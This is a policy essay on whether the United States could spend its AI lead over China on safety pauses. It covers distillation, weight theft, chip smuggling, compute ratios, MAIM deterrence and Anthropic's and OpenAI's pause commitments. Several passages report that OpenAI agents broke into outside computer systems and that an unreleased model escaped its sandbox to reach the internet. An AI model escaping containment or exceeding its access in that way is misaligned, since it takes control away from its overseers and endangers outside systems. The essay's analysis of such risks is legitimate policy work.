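The 2026 essay *America First* argues that if Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, American companies might be able to slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. It acknowledges that this is speculation and that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques American ones now use. Its evidence is mainly a few social media posts, including one researcher's rough estimate of where the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from. The essay calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives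 from American models, which would be the best available guide to v.

Distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps it overtake the leader. A developer that trains on a rival's answers can approach the rival's level, but then it has nothing better to copy. So v may be high at the start of a pause and fall as the gap closes, in which case the first months of a pause would use up the most lead.

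A company that stops training but keeps selling its best model leaves that model open to copying. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warns that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems if they can copy the publicly released models those systems are built on. *America First* suggests that American companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. That would protect the lead, but a company that keeps racing in private gains no time for safety work.

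Theft could close the gap much faster. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or algorithmic secrets. Like Aschenbrenner, he doubts that the companies can keep out a determined state without help.

A leader that races ahead also gives thieves something more valuable to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks a country that slowed AI development while quickly improving security could end up further ahead once AI becomes superhuman. Suppose the lead is eight months, and at full speed there is a 60 percent chance that China steals all of it. The expected lead is then 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 months. If a pause uses up three months of the lead but cuts the chance of theft to 20 percent, the expected lead is 5 × 0.8 = 4 months.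 These figures are illustrative, and a pause that doesn't improve security would just give thieves more time.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Copied methods and stolen weights are of limited use without chips to run them on. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the export controls.

Nanos and colleagues draw some of their evidence from public trade statistics. China reports receiving 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Part of this gap is harmless, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, and many servers contain no AI chips. But the Malaysian and Indonesian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary servers. The researchers estimate the trade at a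 minimum of about $11 billion in 2026.

That total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Until recently they could lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access. The report relied on unnamed sources, and less frequent releases might each bring bigger improvements. But if overall progress at Moonshot and other Chinese developers also slowed by half, a six-month American pause would shrink the American lead by one to two months instead of two to four.

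Export controls take time to work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they have slowed China substantially, but that they affect the whole industry more than any single training run. Tightening them on the first day of a pause might not stop the one model that mattered. In the longer run, China's main alternative to smuggling chips is making its own. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, in the Netherlands, has built.

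### Parrack's argument from compute

Avi Parrack thinks people worry about America's lead in AI research when they should worry about its lead in compute. America is only a few months ahead in research, but he estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a gap that would take China years to close. A pause in research wouldn't shrink that gap. He uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they keep selling AI. He assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether the country can do it without falling behind.

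Compute buys more research as AI improves. While people did all the work, extra chips were useful only if there were enough researchers to plan experiments for them. Once AI does much of the work, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Research doesn't divide up perfectly, though. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and might do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. This is close to a square-root rule:

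speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio), and √3.5 ≈ 1.9.

The American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead used twice as much compute for research as its rival does, its research would go about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow, with 43 percent of its compute still free.

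If compute already had this effect, the American lead would have been growing quickly, and it hasn't been. Part of the effect may not have appeared yet, since AI doesn't yet do most of the research. Copying could explain the rest. If Chinese laboratories keep pace with American ones only by copying them, their own research accounts for 1/1.9, or about 53 percent, of their progress. They would then gain a little over three months during a six-month American pause, in the middle of the range implied by the AI Futures Project's figures. Both calculations rest on rough guesses, but they suggest that a pause shrinks the lead by about half the pause's length.

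*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. In its example, the cap lowers that share from 64 percent to about 15 percent. By the square-root rule, this would roughly halve the company's speed. A year under the cap would shrink the American lead by about three months if China kept copying, and by less than one month if it couldn't. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

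Parrack also argues that if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or the armed forces, and put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else. If three American companies each matched China's research compute separately, the ratio would still be 15.

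He also suggests that pacing might not slow progress at all, because haste leads to accidents. After its agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to stop training and cancel a release, and it lost weeks or months to its failures. This is a good reason for one company to be careful, but it is weaker evidence about the national lead, because Anthropic and Google kept working while OpenAI was stopped.

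### Three ways the compute advantage could fail

The first of Parrack's three objections to his own argument is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. He estimates that each leading American company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. If that fraction were a quarter, the company would have twice as much compute as all of China. A company with a 3.5-fold advantage over its Chinese counterpart could have that much only if the counterpart held 57 percent of China's total. If the counterpart held less than 29 percent, a pooled Chinese project would have more compute than any single American company. Transformer found no concerted Chinese effort to pool compute, and Washington could respond to one by pooling American compute, as the president does in *AI 2027*.

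Export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. If China's compute tripled, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2, and its research would be only 8 percent faster than China's. It would need 86 percent of its compute to keep level. China would need time to build that many data centres, so American officials would probably have some warning. The AI Futures Project relies on that warning when it says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent.

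Finally, America might misjudge the gap and fall behind. Brose fears that a country could never recover from falling behind, but his argument is strongest if the two countries are otherwise equal. An American lab three months behind but working at 1.9 times its rival's speed would catch up in about 3.3 months (3/0.9). Catching up would take longer if China's better AI had sped up Chinese research, and it could become impossible if China had already used its advantage to attack.

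In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) also thinks that people who fear losing to China misjudge what Beijing can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles when the United States actually was. Vagle and Parrack both base their arguments on how strong China is, whereas *America First* focuses on how much China copies. The difference affects how to protect a paused leader. Export controls matter most if China's weakness is compute, but security and slower public releases matter more if China depends on copying.

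### Whether a bid for dominance invites sabotage

So far the follower has only tried to catch up, but it could also attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that a country that tried to turn its lead into permanent dominance would provoke such an attack.

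"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, assumes, as Katzke and Futerman do, that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest and that its rivals know this. A government that saw a rival getting close would begin with covert sabotage, such as ruining a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually a wider war. Because each side expects this, both should be deterred from trying for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see enough to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

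If they are right, the leader will probably lose much of its lead by taking decisive action. But deterrence could help safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence slows both sides, so the leader can gain time without giving up its lead.

Critics mostly doubt that the threat of sabotage can work as the threat of retaliation does with nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable signal to retaliate, but AI research has no comparable event. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and expects this to take months and be visible from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. No government announced that a line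 was near during the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

Timing makes this harder. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a rival has to detect a secret advance and respond to it faster than the other country can complete it:

detection time + response time < breakout time.

The faster AI improves, the shorter the breakout time. Inspections would speed up detection, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of attack could persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet detect.

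MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, and AI developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In war games where the United States and China sabotaged each other, both kept making progress, but more slowly. Still, if China is eight months behind, delaying the American project by eight months would erase the lead. The United States would then have strong reason to sabotage China's project in return.

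Better security could increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become too well protected for hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes. So the security a leader needs before it can safely pause may also remove its rival's less violent options.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of these critics. RAND's Iskander Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, so stopping it is self-defence. They add that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them. This makes it plausible that governments would be willing to act, but it doesn't show that they would recognise the right moment.

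### Whether a rival could tell a pause from a preparation

From outside, a leader that has paused for safety might look very much like one preparing to attack China with its AI. In either case it might stop releasing new models, tighten its security and move its best people to work they can't discuss. Its data centres would use as much electricity as before, and its staff would be studying its most powerful system in private.

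AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes a rival can make when judging another country's AI progress. It can see a threat where there is none, for example by taking chips stockpiled for cloud computing as evidence of a secret project. It can also miss a real breakthrough. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm might go undetected. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though American intelligence had been watching Chinese AI for years. If missing a breakthrough could mean permanent defeat, a frightened government will prefer to risk a false alarm, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike first.

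The pacing Parrack describes would be easier to recognise than a secret pause, because American companies would visibly be selling more AI. But they could move the chips serving customers back to research at any time, so Beijing would have to judge what America could do next month as well as what it was doing now.

Publishing safety research could help by giving Beijing something to check. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should eventually put a quarter of their compute into safety research and publish the results and most of the code, to stop them from passing off other work as safety research. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how each company divides its compute. China might not trust an auditor chosen in Washington, though, and the leader couldn't show outsiders everything without making theft easier.

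A leader could also try to convince others that it wouldn't use its power against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this as a way to prevent war. Suppose China thinks there is a probability p that America will use its lead to subjugate it, which would do harm H, and that a preventive war would cost China W. It has a reason to attack if

p × H > W.

If subjugation seems four times as bad as war, the threshold is 25 percent. Partial reassurance could therefore be enough, such as lowering China's estimate from 30 percent to 20. But p would rise again if China discovered preparations for sabotage. A leader that wants to use its lead for safety while keeping an attack ready may therefore be unable to make its pause look peaceful.

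Other proposals try to reduce what either side stands to lose. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to discourage conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Resilience lowers H in the inequality. If China expected to survive an American breakthrough, it could wait for better information before reacting, and if the United States were equally confident of surviving a Chinese breakthrough, it could keep a smaller reserve.

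All this assumes that Beijing sees superintelligence as the main goal of AI competition. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. If that is right, they have little reason to attack an American laboratory that has stopped disclosing its progress. That could change if they came to believe what American strategists have written about what the winner of the AI race would gain.

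## Whether a leader would really spend its lead on safety

In April 2025, Amodei proposed that democracies spend part of their lead on interpretability, but in a footnote he doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risk, because AI is worth so much money. He wrote that fighting the market head-on "feels like trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI was dangerous, and he expected that interpretability research would be the most likely source of that evidence.

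He later said the evidence came by accident in the summer of 2026, from the attack by OpenAI's agents. The companies' actions before and after the attack are a fair test of the footnote.

### One company's share of a national lead

No American company can use the whole American lead over China by itself. If the leading American company is N months ahead of China and g months ahead of the next American company, it can slow down by g months and still be first. It can use the other N − g months only by letting an American competitor pass it, unless the government or an agreement also slows that competitor. If N is 8 and g is 1.5, the company can use less than a fifth of the national lead by itself. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were level, so g was about zero.

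If one company slows down alone, another company in the same country takes over first place, so the country stays almost as far ahead of China as before and dangerous AI arrives almost as soon. The company that slowed down makes its own model safer and perhaps gains some influence over the others.

Amodei places great importance on that influence. His November 2026 essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to keep up. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This probably works well for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing test results. Competitors seem less likely to copy a delay, since the easiest response is to overtake the company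 that delayed.

Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead. His theory therefore gives a safety-minded leader a reason to keep its lead, because it would lose some of its power to improve other companies by spending it. But he also says that the method works to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz uses this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) to argue that a company can race to the top from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up more than g months and still race to the top.

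### Two promises to stop

OpenAI made the earliest well-known promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. The company worried that late AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

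OpenAI's Charter commits it to a much larger sacrifice than a pause. If a careful enough rival came close enough to building AGI first, OpenAI would give up the race and help that rival, which would also gain whatever margin it had over the next competitor. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival meets those conditions, and the Charter gives outsiders no way to check that judgment. OpenAI has not stopped competing with Anthropic.

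Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safety measures it had in place, as judged by the policy's requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that unilateral commitment with a promise to delay only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

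Anthropic's old rule depended only on how dangerous the models were and how well the company could protect against them. The new rule also depends on Anthropic having a lead. That fits the idea of spending a lead on safety, but it also lets the company avoid slowing down whenever the race is close. OpenAI's Charter has a similar gap. OpenAI has promised to help a rival that is ahead, and Anthropic has promised to slow down if it is ahead itself, so neither has clearly promised anything when the two are level. Neither company is known to have delayed its work by even a month because of these promises.

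### Caution without a slower race

Anthropic used a lead to strengthen other people's defences when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. It gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest kind of model, until it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The restriction did not delay development, and anyone could see that the model was not on general sale.

The case changed what Amodei asked of governments. In 2025 he wanted "light-touch" rules that made companies disclose their safety practices. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called the danger from such models undeniable and compared frontier AI to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a release. By November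 he wanted governments or licensed testers to be able to block training and internal use as well.

That June, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should act first to slow AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, and that its research institute would help build the systems for a credible pause. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. That is a reasonable view of who has the authority to slow an industry, though it also suits a company that would rather not slow down first.

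In July, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", as the AI Futures Project quotes it. A 28 July copy of the signature list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

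The statement didn't commit its signatories to any delay, so signing it slowed no one's development and left nothing to verify. The AI Daily Brief saw merit in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. Most signatories could reply that they don't run their companies, but Amodei can't, and the reply is less convincing from the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who also signed. Even so, none of them controls more than one company. The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone, which is much more than Amodei had expected in his footnote.

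### OpenAI's pause and the replies of September

The first real interruption came from OpenAI. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a model during testing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay to OpenAI's most powerful models to September and attributes it to a model that got round security safeguards to reach the internet. The two articles may describe the same pause or separate ones.

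Parrack estimates that OpenAI gave up weeks or months of progress. That is the largest sacrifice in this record so far, but OpenAI made it after its own safeguards had failed. A company that can't contain a model has practical reasons to stop training a stronger one, whatever it thinks about the race. The episode suggests that companies do stop after a serious failure, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would stop because they had time to spare.

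Amodei published his September essay some weeks after Heath's report, and most of his competitors welcomed it. According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with it within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Altman said a shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

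Agreeing was easy then because nobody had yet said how much anyone would slow down. OpenAI later tried to work that out. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking his employees through three proposals that the industry has discussed, and expects the company to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Such a limit wouldn't constrain a company until the company reached it, and someone would have to measure intelligence well enough to tell when that happened.

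The American government moved slightly away from Trump's view that the danger was a hoax when it issued a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which is weaker than requiring them.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his November essay, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. The steps below come from *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and misuse classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

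| Step | What Anthropic gives up | Time | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Later pretraining** | An earlier start on its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Outside evaluators working in the company |
| **Waiting period** | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | The same evaluators |
| **Moving staff** | Dozens of technical staff from capability teams, and now over 100 more | No figure in months | The same evaluators |
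| **Holding back releases** | Sales of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Anyone |
| **Limited internal use** | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Until it has done more testing | The same evaluators |

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it different from OpenAI's pause. If he is right, a frontier company has voluntarily given up development time for safety, and the footnote was too pessimistic.

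It is harder to say how much time a leader would spend on safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial compared with that gap, and because OpenAI was level with Anthropic, Anthropic was risking second place. But in September he had wanted an extra year or two for the whole industry, and six weeks at one company is between 6 and 12 percent of that.

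The real delay will be shorter than six weeks. Rojas found a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. But METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, so a six-week delay now might lose as much progress as a three-month delay once did.

Evaluators with employee-level access could see whether a training run had started, but would find it harder to establish why it had started late. Large training runs slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished software, and a company could describe such a delay as caution. The transfer of more than 100 people is more persuasive evidence of caution, because a company that was only waiting for equipment would have little reason to move some of its most senior capability researchers to other work. Anthropic also decides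 for itself in January whether it has made enough progress on safety and security to go ahead.

The waiting period drew the most criticism. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model may help improve its successors, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

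In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström calculates that if Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from being unable to stop its AI, the offer to wait 14 days per generation would postpone that point by 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

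Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström says himself, because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In fact Anthropic's researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs only

w × (1 − 1/k) days.

If k is 1.5, a 14-day wait sets Anthropic back less than five days, and six such waits set it back four weeks. The legal minimum wait that Amodei proposes would set it back 20 to 30 days per model. These figures depend on a guess about k, but a wait always sets research back by less than its full length unless research depends entirely on the new model.

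The wait also allows safety work, which the subtraction leaves out. Parekh notes that safety and security staff are allowed to use the new model from the first day, so for two weeks they can use the company's strongest AI to look for faults in the model itself and in Anthropic's defences before it starts work on its successor. This might be worth more than five days of ordinary delay, especially if the company used the wait to decide whether the model was fit for research. Amodei also says the period may get longer. But Parekh reports that he calls all these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one commitment to pause.

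Häggström takes one side in a wider argument about whether Anthropic and OpenAI should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. He counts Mowshowitz and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin among the supporters, who value a stop partly as a warning, much like the self-destruction option in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*. But the warning would work only once, and if governments ignored it, the company would have lost its place to competitors it considers less careful. A six-week delay risks much less but is also a much weaker warning.

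### What investors made of it

Amodei had compared the market to a freight train, but investors did not react badly to the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It announced the delay eleven days later, and its shares rose by about 7 percent when trading opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

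One morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or liked the prospect of rules that a large company can afford to follow. The rise may also have had an unrelated cause, such as that weekend's rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors immediately punish any delay. Customers may be less patient. *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) describes start-ups worried by the two companies' pledges to slow down.

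A slowdown that binds everyone may suit the leading company. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares. He concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Chinese commentators also suspected that a slowdown would suit Anthropic.

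The suspicion explains the call for a general slowdown better than it explains the November steps, because a unilateral delay lets competitors catch up. It also doesn't fit everything Amodei wants in the law. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas, and that complying with the new rules shouldn't shield a company from negligence lawsuits. A company that wanted only to lock in its position would have asked for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits.

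### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the commitments it had dropped in February. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

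Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters the next day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, was one of the speakers. His name is also on the July letter, which still lists him as an Anthropic employee.

Amodei's November essay, published twelve days after the statement, defends the strategy the statement attacks. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also thinks a halt would let authoritarian states build AI first. Anthropic carries on because he believes it can build AI safely, and he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

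Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that it isn't always obvious when circumstances have left it no choice. His deeper objection is that even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require, so persuading others to copy them doesn't justify the speed that comes with doing so.

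Amodei defends Anthropic by comparing it with a world in which only its competitors exist, while the signatories of the statement ask whether what it is building is safe. A company can do well by Amodei's comparison and still be dangerous. His promise to stop would matter to both sides if anyone knew what would trigger it. The 2023 policy at least tied a pause to tests that outsiders could read about. A change of belief among the company's leaders is much harder to observe, and those leaders now have shareholders and an $81 billion offering to consider.

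### Whether coercion is easier than restraint

The same incentives make the mildest forms of coercion more attractive than restraint. Delaying a model hurts Anthropic and mostly benefits its competitors, whereas tighter US chip controls mostly hurt Chinese developers and benefit Anthropic. Amodei's November essay combines restraint with chip controls, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports as means of restraining China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei sincerely believes that chip controls can gain time for safety, and they may well do so, but a company would have reason to favour them even if it did not care about safety.

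Chip controls also face a powerful opponent in Nvidia, which loses sales when Washington tightens them and whose chief executive was the one who dissented in September. Restraint has several opponents because every frontier company has to give something up, and it requires either all of them to agree or Congress to pass a law.

No company could gain much from a war that threatened its data centres, its customers and the Taiwanese factories that make its chips. A president could order covert sabotage without a new law from Congress or an agreement among four companies, so it would be easier to start than a national slowdown. But the president would also have to answer for the retaliation. The White House seems to want to avoid surprises. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, it chose to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauded.

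The balance could shift if the lead were about to disappear. A government that had cited China as its reason for refusing to slow down, as Trump did, would find it hard to accept Chinese models overtaking American ones. A company that had paused would then be asking for help, and the government could help most quickly by acting against whoever was about to pass it. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown branch, the leader regains its lead partly this way. If companies came to expect such a rescue, they would have less to lose by pausing, and rivals would have more reason to treat a pause as a threat.
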